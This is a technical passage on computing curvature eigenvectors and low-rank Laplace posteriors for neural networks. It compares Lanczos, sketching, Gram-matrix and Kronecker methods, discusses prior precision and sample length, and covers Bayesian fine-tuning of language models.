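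Reorthogonalisation usually adds little arithmetic. For a fully connected network with ten million weights and 50,000 training examples, a thousand matrix-vector products take about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. Reorthogonalising the thousand vectors takes about 2 × 10¹³, or 0.3% as many. If the products use only 500 examples, the ratio rises to about a third. Granziol and Juarev measured a total overhead of 1.8% for eight steps with reorthogonalisation on a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

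Memory is the bigger cost. As Miani and colleagues point out, Lanczos without reorthogonalisation needs only three vectors at a time and can release the others as it goes, whereas reorthogonalisation has to keep every one. For a network with ten million weights, 1,000 vectors take

1,000 × 10,000,000 × 4 bytes = 40 GB

in single precision. This is the entire memory of the smaller version of the NVIDIA A100, a widely used data-centre processor. A network ten times larger could keep only 100 eigenvectors in the same space.

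### Sketching to run products in parallel

Each Lanczos step needs the result of the one before, so extra machines can share the examples within a product but cannot run several products at once. Fernandez and colleagues avoided this with a sketched decomposition, which multiplies the matrix by many random vectors independently. Their version takes five steps:

1. Draw slightly more than k random vectors and multiply the Hessian H by each.
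2. Make most of the resulting vectors perpendicular, which gives a basis Q that approximately contains the stiff directions.
3. Take the inner products of all the results from step 1 with a fresh set of random vectors.
4. If H is close to QCQᵀ for some small matrix C, these inner products determine C. Solve for it by least squares.
5. Compute the eigenvectors u of C, and return Qu.

An older and simpler method obtains C by multiplying H by every column of Q, which doubles the number of products. The random vectors in step 3 avoid this second round of products. They have to be new because reusing the vectors from step 1 would correlate the errors in Q with those in C.

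Fernandez and colleagues used this method to compute more than 1,000 eigenpairs of the Hessian of ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million weights. The basis had 1,500 vectors, and each product used 5,000 images. One decomposition took a bit over a day on up to fifteen A100s. The products accounted for most of the computation, and the final orthogonalisation ran on a machine with 400 GB of main memory. On a network with 7,030 weights, where they could compute the exact eigenvectors, the sketched stiff subspace had nearly the same overlap with the largest weights as the exact one.

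The method is less accurate for the last of the k eigenvectors. A random vector multiplied by H contains every eigenvector in proportion to its eigenvalue, including those beyond the k wanted. Under a power law with s = 1, the components beyond the 1,000th have a combined length about 32 times that of the 1,000th. The last few hundred sketched eigenvectors are therefore likely to be mixtures of true eigenvectors. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that precision falls sharply near the end, and their main results concern much smaller k. A posterior that needs 1,000 reliable eigenvectors should be computed from a basis of well over 1,000 vectors, which takes more memory.

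Their further objection, that Lanczos is numerically unstable, applies mainly to the version without reorthogonalisation. Reorthogonalised Lanczos needs the same amount of storage as sketching. The stronger reason to prefer sketching is that its matrix-vector products can run in parallel.

### Sketching to save memory

Miani and colleagues instead use sketching to shorten the vectors. They run Lanczos without reorthogonalisation and compress each vector from P numbers to a much smaller number s as soon as it is computed. The compression flips the signs of random entries, applies a Fourier transform and keeps s random entries of the result. This approximately preserves inner products. After k steps, they orthogonalise the compressed vectors, and they prove that this gives nearly the same answer as orthogonalising the full vectors before compressing them. Up to logarithmic factors, storage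 falls from Pk numbers to k²/ε², where ε is the error they tolerate.

With k = 1,000, ε = 0.1, a 1% chance of failure, and the theorem's unspecified constant set to one, s comes to about 18 million, more than the ten million weights in each original vector. If we ignored the logarithmic factors, the sketched vectors would need only 10⁸ numbers in total, or 0.4 GB instead of 40 GB. The guarantee becomes useful for larger networks, because s grows only with the logarithm of P. At a billion weights, the same calculation reduces memory by a factor of about forty. A sketch much smaller than the theorem requires may still work. Miani and colleagues report that their method beats existing ones when memory is scarce, because the extra eigenvectors that fit into the same memory more than make up for the compression error.

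The drawback is that the full eigenvectors are lost, and the compressed ones cannot be used to sample the weights. They are still enough to measure how much of a new gradient lies in the stiff subspace, and so to score the uncertainty of a linearised prediction.

### Decomposing a smaller matrix

When there are few examples, a much smaller matrix contains the same information. The GGN equals BᵀB, where B stacks the matrices Λ_n^{1/2} J_n and has N·O rows and P columns. The Gram matrix BBᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between rows of B, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the GGN. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact. If u is a unit eigenvector of BBᵀ with non-zero eigenvalue λ, then Bᵀu/√λ is a unit eigenvector of the GGN with the same eigenvalue. Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig built ViViT (2022) on this low-rank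 structure.

For the two-weight network, B is the single row (10, 10), so the Gram matrix is the number 200. Dividing (10, 10) by √200 gives (1, 1)/√2, the stiff direction found earlier.

With 100 images and ten classes, the Gram matrix is 1,000×1,000, and a laptop can find all its eigenvectors in about a second. Nothing has to converge, so the result is exact for those 100 images. Each layer adds its own inner products to the Gram matrix, so there is no need to store B, and one backward pass then recovers each eigenvector. But the matrix grows with the square of N·O. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it would take up a terabyte. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs per token, so even a short text makes the matrix too large unless each token contributes a single label sampled from the model, as in the unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix.

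Kronecker factoring replaces the GGN with an approximation that is easier to decompose. For one layer, the approximation is M̄ ⊗ A, the form given by the decoupling conjecture, where M̄ is the output Hessian and A is the input autocorrelation. If c is an eigenvector of M̄ with eigenvalue μ, and d is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue ν, then c ⊗ d is an eigenvector of M̄ ⊗ A with eigenvalue μν. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but decomposing two 1,000×1,000 matrices gives all million eigenvectors of the approximation. Storing them in factored form takes two million numbers, and computing any one of them from its factors takes almost no time. Martens and Grosse introduced this approximation as K-FAC in 2015. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each μν with the curvature measured along that eigenvector.

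Both versions treat the layers separately, so every eigenvector lies within a single layer. In the two-weight network each weight is its own layer, so the Kronecker approximation gives each weight a curvature of 100 and misses the cancellation that makes (1, −1) sloppy. EK-FAC uses the same eigenvectors, so it can't fix this. Granziol and Juarev's finding that block-diagonal approximations fail badly on language models suggests that the problem isn't limited to toy examples.

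The table sets out the cases that suit each method, where n is the number of examples used.

| Method | Main work | Main storage | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | Repeated products | One vector | The stiffest direction alone |
| Lanczos with reorthogonalisation | More than k products, in sequence | More than k vectors | Tens or hundreds of accurate eigenvectors |
| Sketched decomposition | More than k products, in parallel | More than k vectors | Large k and many machines |
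| Sketched Lanczos | About k products, in sequence | k compressed vectors | Uncertainty scores for very large P |
| Gram matrix | Inner products of n·O rows | (n·O)² numbers | Few examples and few outputs |
| Kronecker factors | A few passes over the data | Two small matrices per layer | Networks too large to store k full vectors |

### How many examples the eigenvectors need

Every method needs less compute with fewer examples, and a small sample can be enough to estimate the stiffest direction. Edeling and Coveney tested this on a recurrent network with about 1.6 million weights, which generates molecular structures as strings of characters. Its training set holds 1.25 million strings, or 58.7 million tokens. They drew samples of 500 to 3,000 strings and computed the top eigenvector five times at each size. They then compared the results with five reference vectors computed from 10,000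 strings, using the absolute inner product, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The inner products varied visibly with samples of 500 and 1,000 strings, but nearly all were close to 1 with larger samples. Edeling and Coveney chose 2,000 strings, about 0.16% of the training set.

In one run at 3,000 strings, the eigenvector had an inner product of only about 0.14 with each of the five references. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have an inner product below 0.001, so the eigenvector was still weakly aligned with the references. Edeling and Coveney think the Lanczos algorithm most likely failed to converge.

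They suggest catching such failures without a reference vector by repeating the calculation several times and tabulating the inner products between all pairs of results. A failed run shows up as a row and column of low values. The Lanczos error estimate b_m|u_m|, where u_m is the last entry of u, takes less computation because it needs only one run, but it cannot detect an eigenvector that has converged perfectly on an unrepresentative sample. Repeating the run with different samples can detect both this problem and incomplete convergence.

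This experiment concerns only the first eigenvector, and Edeling and Coveney retained at most three for this network. Later eigenvectors have smaller gaps between their eigenvalues, so 2,000 strings may be far too few to estimate the 500th. Fernandez and colleagues chose 5,000 images, five from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Five per class is a sensible minimum, given how closely the outlier eigenvalues follow the classes, but it doesn't establish that the later eigenvectors are stable.

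With n examples, the rank is at most n·O, so k must stay well below this number. Eigenvalues computed from a sum over n examples must also be multiplied by N/n to estimate λ_i for the whole training set. For 2,000 of 1.25 million strings, this factor is 625.

Even after rescaling, the largest eigenvalues computed from a small sample tend to be too high, because the algorithm selects directions in which that sample has high curvature, and part of that curvature is due to chance. Measuring vᵀGv on fresh examples removes this bias and requires one more product per eigenvector.

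### Reusing the basis from training

Some optimisers already compute stiff directions during training. In *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*, Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) used one of these, Low Rank Saddle Free Newton, to train networks that stand in for slow physical simulations. The optimiser estimates the top r eigenvectors of the Hessian with a randomised decomposition. It takes shorter steps along stiff directions, and uses the absolute value of each eigenvalue so that it doesn't move towards saddle points along directions of negative curvature.

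After training, they kept the r eigenvectors and recomputed only the eigenvalues, this time with their signs. This took r Hessian-vector products and no new decomposition. All the retained eigenvalues were non-negative, so the full Hessian gave a valid covariance and they didn't need the GGN.

The shortcut assumes that the stiff subspace stays nearly fixed late in training. Gur-Ari and colleagues observed that it changes little after an early period, which makes the assumption plausible for the outliers, but less so for directions deep in the bulk. The r products can also be used to test the assumption without extra computation. If V holds the old eigenvectors, the products give HV, and the part of HV outside the span of V shows how far the subspace has moved. The r×r matrix VᵀHV shows how the eigenvectors have rotated within the subspace, and decomposing that matrix corrects them. However,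 the shortcut only helps people who trained with a second-order optimiser, and most networks are trained with first-order methods such as Adam.

### Language models

For a model with 100 billion weights, each vector takes 400 GB in single precision, so 1,000 eigenvectors would take 400 TB. Training software splits such a model across many processors, and the usual code for Hessian products would first have to gather the pieces. With finite differences, each processor can instead shift its own share of the weights, and the communication is almost the same as for two ordinary gradients.

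Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, had already run Lanczos on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, using several processors in one machine. Granziol and Juarev reached 100 billion weights by spreading the work over many machines. On eight processors, with a model of 32 billion weights, their matrix-vector product took 22 seconds, compared with 90 for the earlier software, despite a larger batch.

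These calculations produced spectral densities rather than eigenvectors to keep. Vardan Papyan had adopted Lanczos for this purpose in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), after finding a rival technique "temperamental and problematic". After a run from a random starting vector, the squared first entry of each eigenvector u of T estimates the share of eigenvalues that lie near the corresponding θ. Averaging over several starting vectors reduces the noise. Estimating the density requires no stored basis, and loss of orthogonality harms the estimate less than it harms eigenvectors. Fifen and colleagues cite a result that Lanczos still converges without orthogonality.

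The eigenvalue density is still worth estimating before any eigenvectors are computed, because it gives an estimate of how many eigenvalues exceed α and so how large k should be. If 1,000 of ten million eigenvalues lie above α, the starting vector alone introduces an error of only about 5% in the count. The run must also be long enough to separate those eigenvalues from the rest.

Actual eigenvectors can be computed at a smaller scale or with stronger approximations. According to Granziol and Juarev's comparison of earlier work, researchers have used EK-FAC on models with one to ten billion weights to trace outputs back to training examples. Another option is to leave most of the weights fixed. Edeling and Coveney point to Laplace-LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model through small additional matrices and places a posterior on those matrices alone. If these matrices contain ten million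 weights, storing 1,000 eigenvectors again takes 40 GB, regardless of the size of the rest of the model, but every matrix-vector product still requires passes through the whole network.

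## The view that each direction should keep its Bayesian variance

The most direct way to use the top k eigenvectors is to apply Bayes' rule unchanged. The Laplace posterior then has variance 1/(λ_i + α) along direction i, so sloppy directions keep nearly all of the prior variance, 1/α. On this view, the data and the prior determine the variance in every direction, and giving a sloppy direction less would mean claiming knowledge about the weights that comes from neither.

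The variance in sloppy directions is also useful in practice, because it makes a Laplace posterior less certain about unfamiliar inputs, as it should be.

This view's weak point is the prior, because the posterior along a sloppy direction is nearly a copy of it. Researchers choose an independent Gaussian prior with one shared variance mainly for convenience. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, consider the assumption of independent weights problematic. They add that a good prior over weights is almost impossible to write down, because nobody can interpret the individual weights. The variance in the sloppy directions is therefore only as credible as the choice of α.

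### A covariance and a sampler from k eigenvectors

Let the k columns of V be the top eigenvectors, and treat all other curvature as zero. The posterior precision, which is the inverse of the covariance, is then

V diag(λ_i) Vᵀ + αI

Inverting a general P×P matrix takes work proportional to P³. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a matrix after a low-rank change, needs only the inverse of a k×k matrix:

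Σ = α⁻¹I − α⁻¹V [diag(1/λ_i) + α⁻¹VᵀV]⁻¹ Vᵀα⁻¹

The eigenvectors are perpendicular unit vectors, so VᵀV is the identity. The matrix in square brackets is therefore diagonal, with entries 1/λ_i + 1/α, and its inverse has entries αλ_i/(λ_i + α). This gives

Σ = α⁻¹ [I − V diag(λ_i/(λ_i + α)) Vᵀ]

The formula starts from the prior covariance and removes a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + α) of the variance along each stiff direction. These fractions add up to the effective dimensionality.

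Sampling requires a square root of Σ. Weber and colleagues use a formula from Roy and colleagues, which starts from a vector z of P independent standard normal numbers:

w = w* + α^(−1/2) [z − V diag(1 − √(α/(λ_i + α))) Vᵀz]

The product Vᵀz gives the component of the noise along each stiff direction. The bracket multiplies that component by √(α/(λ_i + α)) and leaves the rest of z unchanged. After multiplication by α^(−1/2), the noise along eigenvector i has a standard deviation of 1/√(λ_i + α), as required.

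In the two-weight network at (1, 1), with α = 1 and λ = 200 along the stiff direction, suppose z = (1, 0.5). Adding z directly would give the weights (2, 1.5) and a prediction of 3. The sampler first shrinks the stiff component of z to 7% of its length, giving (0.303, −0.197). The sampled weights are (1.303, 0.803), and the prediction is 1.046, which is within the noise of 0.1 around the target of 1.

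Each sample takes two multiplications by V, or about 4Pk operations. For ten million weights and 1,000 eigenvectors this is 4 × 10¹⁰, about as much as passing 2,000 examples through a fully connected network of that size. In linearised prediction, the output covariance at an input with Jacobian J becomes

JΣJᵀ = α⁻¹ [JJᵀ − JV diag(λ_i/(λ_i + α)) (JV)ᵀ]

The same approach works when the prior isn't the same in every direction. Singh and colleagues, whose networks stand in for physical simulations, write the Woodbury formula for an arbitrary Gaussian prior with covariance Γ:

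Σ = Γ − ΓV [diag(1/λ_i) + VᵀΓV]⁻¹ VᵀΓ

The matrix in brackets is no longer diagonal, but it is still only k×k. However, the directions with the k largest λ_i may not be the best ones to keep, because the data add little in a stiff direction that the prior already constrains tightly. Go and Chen (2023), in *Accurate, scalable, and efficient Bayesian optimal experimental design with derivative-informed neural operators*, choose where to place sensors for a physical system, using a prior that favours smooth solutions. They keep the top eigenvectors of Γ^(1/2) H Γ^(1/2), which measures curvature relative to the prior. With one shared α, the eigenvalues of this matrix are λ_i/α, so the order of the directions stays the same.

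### The precision is low-rank, but the covariance is not

Σ has full rank, although researchers sometimes call it a low-rank covariance. It is a multiple of the identity minus a low-rank matrix, while the precision is a multiple of the identity plus a low-rank matrix. The two matrices share their eigenvectors in reverse order, so the covariance's top eigenvectors are the sloppy directions. Compressing Σ in the usual way, by keeping only its largest eigenvalues, would discard every stiff direction. It also wouldn't identify particular sloppy directions, because P − k of them have the same variance, 1/α.

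Mishkin, Kunstner and colleagues (2018), in *SLANG*, also give the precision a low-rank part, but they learn it during training. Their method is a form of variational inference, which adjusts the mean and covariance of a Gaussian to fit the data well on average while staying close to the prior. The precision has the form UUᵀ + D, where U has L columns and D is diagonal with one entry per weight. Each training step works as follows:

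1. Draw a weight vector from the current Gaussian and compute the gradients of M training examples there.
2. Add up the outer products of these gradients, rescale the sum to the full dataset and add the prior precision.
3. Average the result with the old precision, which raises the rank of the low-rank part to at most L + M.
4. Keep its top L eigenvectors, and add the diagonal entries of the discarded part to D.
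5. Move the mean along the gradient, multiplied by the new covariance.

The outer products in step 2 form the empirical Fisher, which is zero at a perfect fit. SLANG computes it at sampled weights, where the fit is usually imperfect, so it is less likely to vanish. Step 4 adds the discarded curvature back but assigns it to individual weights, as a diagonal approximation does, so the posterior may be too narrow in some sloppy directions. In Mishkin and colleagues' experiment on USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits, SLANG's covariance became more like that of an unrestricted Gaussian as L grew, whereas a purely diagonal Gaussian severely underestimated the variances.

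SWAG, which Maddox and others proposed in 2019, gives the covariance itself a low-rank part. It continues training with a fairly high learning rate, averages the weights along the way, and estimates the covariance from their deviations from that average. The covariance is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a low-rank matrix built from the most recent deviations, typically 20. Its top eigenvectors are therefore directions in which the optimiser moved a lot, and SWAG uses neither λ_i nor α. Gradients along a very sloppy direction are tiny, so the optimiser may hardly move that way before training ends. SWAG can then give that direction a variance far below 1/α.

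### What the discarded directions receive

The low-rank formula gives a discarded direction the variance 1/α, which is too large by a factor of 1 + λ_i/α. Some other methods give it no variance at all. Summed over the discarded directions, the formula's error is

(1/α) Σ_{i>k} λ_i/(λ_i + α)

This equals the discarded directions' contribution to the effective dimensionality, divided by α. Setting their variance to zero instead removes a total variance of Σ_{i>k} 1/(λ_i + α), which is nearly (P − k)/α when most of the discarded directions are sloppy.

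With the earlier power law, λ_i = 10⁵/i and α = 10, a network with ten million weights and k = 100 has about 69,000 effective dimensions among the discarded directions. Giving those directions the prior's variance overstates their total posterior variance by only 0.7%, while giving them zero variance removes all of it.

However, the total understates the error's effect on predictions, because it counts a direction that barely affects them as much as one that affects them strongly. The sum of λ_i times the variance measures the effect on linearised predictions for the training inputs. For the exact posterior, this sum equals the effective dimensionality, about 69,100. The low-rank formula gives 115,200, two thirds too high. Keeping 10,000 eigenvectors instead of 100 reduces the excess to 10%.

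Zero variance often arises by accident. For example, m steps of the Lanczos algorithm on GGN + αI give the covariance QT⁻¹Qᵀ, where Q holds the Lanczos vectors and T is the small matrix the algorithm builds. This covariance assigns zero variance to every direction orthogonal to the columns of Q, and Fifen and colleagues point out that these directions include those with the largest posterior variances.

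They correct it in two parts. The first calculates how the explored subspace and the rest of the space affect each other's variance. This is possible because only one number links them: b_m, the length of the vector left over at the last Lanczos step. The second part gives all the remaining directions a single variance ω, equal to the average of their true variances. They estimate this average with short Lanczos runs that start from random vectors outside the explored subspace, and remove any component inside it after every step. The corrected covariance has the right total variance, apart from the error in this estimate.

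The average can be far too large for moderately stiff directions when the spectrum has no gap. In the power-law example, the discarded directions have an average variance of 0.0993, close to the prior variance of 0.1, but the 101st direction should have a variance of 0.001. The average is clearly better than zero, but it is hardly better than the prior variance 1/α for the moderately stiff directions, which outnumber the retained ones. Fifen and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot represent a widely spread set of variances.

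They tested the correction on a convolutional network that classifies small images of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The network has 11,878 weights, few enough that they could also compute the exact Laplace posterior. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the exact and approximate distributions of the linearised outputs, averaged over test images, and the average negative log-probability of the correct test labels. Lower is better for both. The subspace methods use 1,000 dimensions.

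| Method | KL divergence | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | – | 0.2613 |
| Exact Laplace | 0 | 0.2498 |
| Corrected Lanczos | 0.016 | 0.2499 |
| Kronecker factors | 0.98 | 0.2604 |
| Best subspace, zero variance elsewhere | 1.44 | 0.2518 |
| Best subspace, prior variance elsewhere | 4.55 | 0.3509 |
| Diagonal | 5.25 | 0.2536 |
| SWAG | – | 0.2655 |

The poor result for prior variance is weaker evidence against the low-rank formula than it looks, because it comes from a different covariance. The "best subspace" contains the directions that best reproduce the variance of the predictions, and these are not the top eigenvectors of the curvature. Any stiff direction outside that subspace therefore receives the full prior variance. The low-rank formula avoids this error by keeping the stiffest directions first.

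The results were different for a residual network with 672,890 weights on CIFAR-10. With 20 dimensions, the prior's variance gave a lower KL divergence than the corrected method (0.070 against 0.152), as it did with 50 and 100. With 200 dimensions, the corrected method gave the lower divergence (0.009 against 0.031). With 500 dimensions, the test loss was 0.372 for zero variance, 0.360 for the prior's variance and 0.357 for the corrected method, compared with 0.376 for the single network. These gaps are roughly the size of the standard errors or smaller.

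Fifen and colleagues say the prior's variance performed well because they estimated the GGN from only 200 images. Its rank is therefore at most 2,000, and more than 99% of its eigenvalues are zero. The prior's variance is exactly right in the directions with zero eigenvalues. But the same bound applies to the FashionMNIST network, where more than 80% of the eigenvalues must be zero, so the two experiments differ only in degree. A GGN computed from all the training images could have many more small, non-zero eigenvalues, and neither experiment tests that case.

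The table also shows that a good test loss is weak evidence of an accurate posterior. The diagonal approximation has a lower test loss than Kronecker factors but five times the KL divergence.

### Setting the prior precision

Since the sloppy directions take their variance from α, the method needs a way to choose it. Daxberger and colleagues describe two. One can try several values and keep the one that predicts held-out data best. Or one can maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over all weights under the prior, which needs no held-out data. The Laplace approximation gives its logarithm as

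log p(data | α) ≈ −L(w*) − (α/2)‖w*‖² − ½ Σ_i log(1 + λ_i/α)

The second term favours a small α, because a tight prior makes the trained weights improbable. The third favours a large α, because a wide prior spreads its probability over many weights that the data rule out. The data rule out nothing along a direction with λ_i = 0, which contributes log 1 = 0 to the sum, so a wide prior carries no penalty there.

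Holding w* and the λ_i fixed, the derivative with respect to α is

−½‖w*‖² + (1/2α) Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + α)

Setting it to zero gives MacKay's condition α‖w*‖² = γ, where γ is the effective dimensionality. Since γ depends on α, one starts with a guess for α and updates γ and α in turn until they converge. For the two-weight network, ‖w*‖² is about 2 and γ is about 1, so α is about 0.5.

Truncating the spectrum biases this choice. With only k eigenvalues, γ cannot exceed k, so α cannot exceed k/‖w*‖². If the discarded eigenvalues would have added many effective dimensions, α is too small and the posterior variance along every sloppy direction is too large. This adds to the error from treating the discarded curvature as zero.

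Weber and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing α on a small regression problem, fitting a network with 50 hidden units to noisy samples of a sine wave. They used Lanczos eigenvectors and linearised prediction, and fitted α and the noise level together by gradient descent. The test loss was 0.51 with the marginal likelihood and 0.50 when they optimised the predictive loss directly. When they instead fixed the noise level and chose α by grid search, the marginal likelihood did better, with a test loss of 0.94 against 1.38. These results come from one toy problem, so they don't show which method is better in general, but they suggest that the noise level can matter as much as the rule for α.

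The choice between linearised and sampled prediction mattered more. Running the sampled weights through the real network raised the Lanczos losses to between 2.4 and 2.9. When only the last layer had a posterior, the loss rose by no more than 0.3 in any setting. A network is linear in its last-layer weights, so linearisation is exact there. This suggests that sampling did so badly with all the weights mainly because of the network's nonlinearity.

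Fifen and colleagues' experiments show how α can end up on the wrong scale. They fitted α to the curvature of the 200 images, then multiplied both by 250 to represent the full training set. This leaves every ratio λ_i/α unchanged, and so γ too, but it makes α‖w*‖² 250 times larger than MacKay's condition requires. They note that the rescaled α is not optimal for the rescaled curvature, and say that refitting it would have taken too much computation. Their posteriors are therefore narrower than if they had chosen α to maximize the marginal likelihood.

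### The length of a sample

MacKay's condition also determines how far the samples lie from the trained weights. The average squared length of the noise is the sum of the variances,

Σ_i 1/(λ_i + α) = (P − γ)/α

Substituting α = γ/‖w*‖² gives

average of ‖w − w*‖² = ‖w*‖² × (P − γ)/γ

For a network with P = 800,000 and γ = 2,500, the ratio (P − γ)/γ is 319. Its square root is about 18, so the noise is about 18 times as long as the vector of trained weights.

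This is a typical sample. The squared length is a sum over almost 800,000 independent directions, so its random fluctuations nearly cancel, and the length varies by only about 0.1% from sample to sample. Practically no samples lie near the trained weights, even though the Gaussian's density is highest there. In the two-weight network, by contrast, P is 2 and γ is about 1, so the noise is only about as long as the weight vector.

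The factor of 18 comes from the difference between γ and P. MacKay's condition sets the prior's standard deviation to ‖w*‖/√2,500, or ‖w*‖/50. The root-mean-square size of the trained weights is ‖w*‖/√800,000, or about ‖w*‖/894.

MacKay's reasoning is sound for a linear model at its MAP estimate. There the prior pulls the weights to zero along every direction that the data leave undetermined, so only the γ determined directions provide evidence about the typical size of the weights. A neural network may not satisfy this assumption, because training starts from random weights and the loss barely moves them along sloppy directions. If weight decay is weak or training is short, much of the initial random vector may remain. It then adds to ‖w*‖² without adding to γ, which lowers α and increases the norm of the noise further.

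Truncation can make the samples longer still. If only 100 eigenvectors are available for the same network, γ is at most 100 and the noise is at least 89 times as long as the weights. To make the noise no longer than the weights, α would have to be about 320 times the value that MacKay's condition gives with γ = 2,500. Fifen and colleagues' rescaling uses a similar factor, 250. With the rescaling, their CIFAR-10 network has an α of about 2,900 and the noise is about 15 units long, compared with about 240 without it.

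In the linearised model, such long steps do no harm on the training inputs, because moving along null-space directions doesn't change the predictions there at all. In the real network, they can ruin the predictions, which is the main practical reason for restricting the variance to a chosen subspace.

### Fine-tuned language models

Another way to shorten the noise is to give fewer weights a posterior. For language models, researchers usually do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix W⁰ fixed and learns a small correction:

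W = W⁰ + s·BA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and s is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix with r = 8, the correction has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Yang and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA in 2024. After ordinary fine-tuning, it uses Kronecker-factored curvature to place a posterior on A and B. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes the method among its baselines and describes Laplace-LoRA's predictions as samples of approximate logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities.

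The product BA has the same kind of exact sloppiness as the two-weight network. For any invertible r×r matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the model unchanged. With r = 8, this gives each adapted matrix 64 null-space directions. Kronecker factors do not capture this cancellation, as in the two-weight network. This error does not affect linearised predictions, because these directions leave the output unchanged to first order on every input. It could affect predictions made by running sampled adapters through the model.

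The benefit of such posteriors is less clear than the early results suggested. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared Laplace-LoRA and other methods on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They argue that the standard tests, multiple-choice questions inherited from the Laplace-LoRA work, leave fine-tuning little room to improve accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. In such cases, a Bayesian method mainly corrects the model's confidence, and it takes a lot of computation to do so.

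That confidence sometimes needs correcting. On Winogrande, where the model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but also raised the test loss from 1.66 to 2.61. The loss rose because the model assigned very low probabilities to the correct answers it missed. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, accuracy barely changed and the loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76.

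A much simpler remedy is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one number fitted to validation data. Samplawski and colleagues found it often competitive in the standard tests. They show this against two newer Bayesian methods, so it isn't direct evidence about Laplace-LoRA:

- BLoB learns a separate mean and variance for each entry of A during fine-tuning.
- Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise of a single size to a finished adapter, and searches for the largest noise that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance.

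Temperature scaling cannot replace a posterior for every purpose, because it never changes a single network's top-ranked answer and does not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. A posterior could change the ranking and make that distinction, but a test on questions like those in the training set shows little of this benefit. Samplawski and colleagues therefore added tasks with more to learn and with shifts between training and test data. In Circuit Logic, for example, a model can train on drawings of logic circuits and then be tested on the same kind of problem written as formulas.

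They also found that the methods' results on Winogrande converged as the training set grew. The formula for the posterior variance implies a similar trend. Adding data scales up every non-zero λ_i, so the posterior narrows along all the directions that affect predictions on familiar inputs. The remaining variance is in directions that affect predictions only on unfamiliar inputs.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) builds the uncertainty into fine-tuning instead of adding it afterwards, which avoids computing the Hessian. It reports better test losses and competitive accuracy on models with up to 30 billion weights. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps the Kronecker-factored curvature but applies it to a fixed pretrained model without adapters. The original weight matrices have far more sloppy directions than the adapters, so the choice of prior precision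 becomes more important again.

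## The view that only the stiff directions should vary

In a large network, almost all the variance of a Laplace posterior lies in sloppy directions, where it is little more than a copy of the prior. Edeling and Coveney leave that variance out. They let the weights vary only along the k stiffest eigenvectors, the columns of V:

w = w* + Vz, where z_i has mean 0 and variance 1/(λ_i + α)

The covariance V diag(1/(λ_i + α)) Vᵀ has rank k, so it is low-rank. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), with α = 1, z is a single number with a standard deviation of 0.07. A step of that size gives the weights (1.05, 1.05) and a prediction of 1.10.

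Edeling and Coveney argue that only the stiff directions carry information from the data. The sloppy ones are so numerous that together they can move samples out of the region where the Laplace approximation holds, which makes the predictive intervals too wide. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, adds that if a method can use only a fixed number of directions, including flat ones wastes part of that number on weight changes that hardly affect the predictions.

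Keeping only the stiff directions means keeping only the smallest variances, which shrink further as the dataset grows. Edeling and Coveney address this problem by changing the scale of the posterior.

### Replacing the summed loss with the mean loss

They use generalised Bayesian inference, a framework that allows other losses to take the place of the negative log-likelihood. Their choice is the mean loss, which divides every λ_i by N. The variance along a retained direction becomes

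1/(λ_i/N + α)

Using the mean loss instead of the summed loss treats the whole dataset as if it carried the information of one average example. Suppose the two-weight network had 100 measurements at x = 1 instead of one. The standard deviation of its linearised prediction would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 with the summed loss, but stay at 0.1 with the mean loss.

Edeling and Coveney set α by applying MacKay's condition inside the subspace, using the length of Vᵀw* instead of the length of w*. They found that the full weight vector gave far too large a prior variance. They set k by starting with one direction and adding more, refitting α each time, until the coverage, the percentage of held-out observations inside their 90% intervals, is at least 90%.

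They tested both scalings on two regression problems. One is to fit the function sin(4πx) + sin(7πx) for x from 0 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, using a network with 2,701 weights. The other is to predict the strength of concrete from eight properties of the mixture, using a network with about a million weights. The table shows how many directions they needed when they ran the sampled weights through the real network.

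| Problem | Training examples | Mean loss | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine function | 50 | 2 | 31 |
| Sine function | 1,000 | 2 | 43 |
| Concrete strength | 927 | 3 | More than 50 (about 60% coverage at 50) |

With 1,000 examples and the summed loss, the sine predictions were also poor. The 43 directions included weakly curved ones with large variances, and the average prediction drifted away from the trained network's prediction. Linearised prediction removed the drift but left the intervals too narrow. With 50 directions, intervals meant to cover 95% of the observations covered about 75% when N was 100 and 40% when N was 1,000.

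In the concrete network, the curvature of the three retained directions was also concentrated in a small fraction of the weights. Edeling and Coveney scored each weight by squaring its entry in each eigenvector, multiplying by the corresponding eigenvalue, and summing over the eigenvectors. The top 1,000 weights, 0.1% of all weights, accounted for about 95% of the total score.

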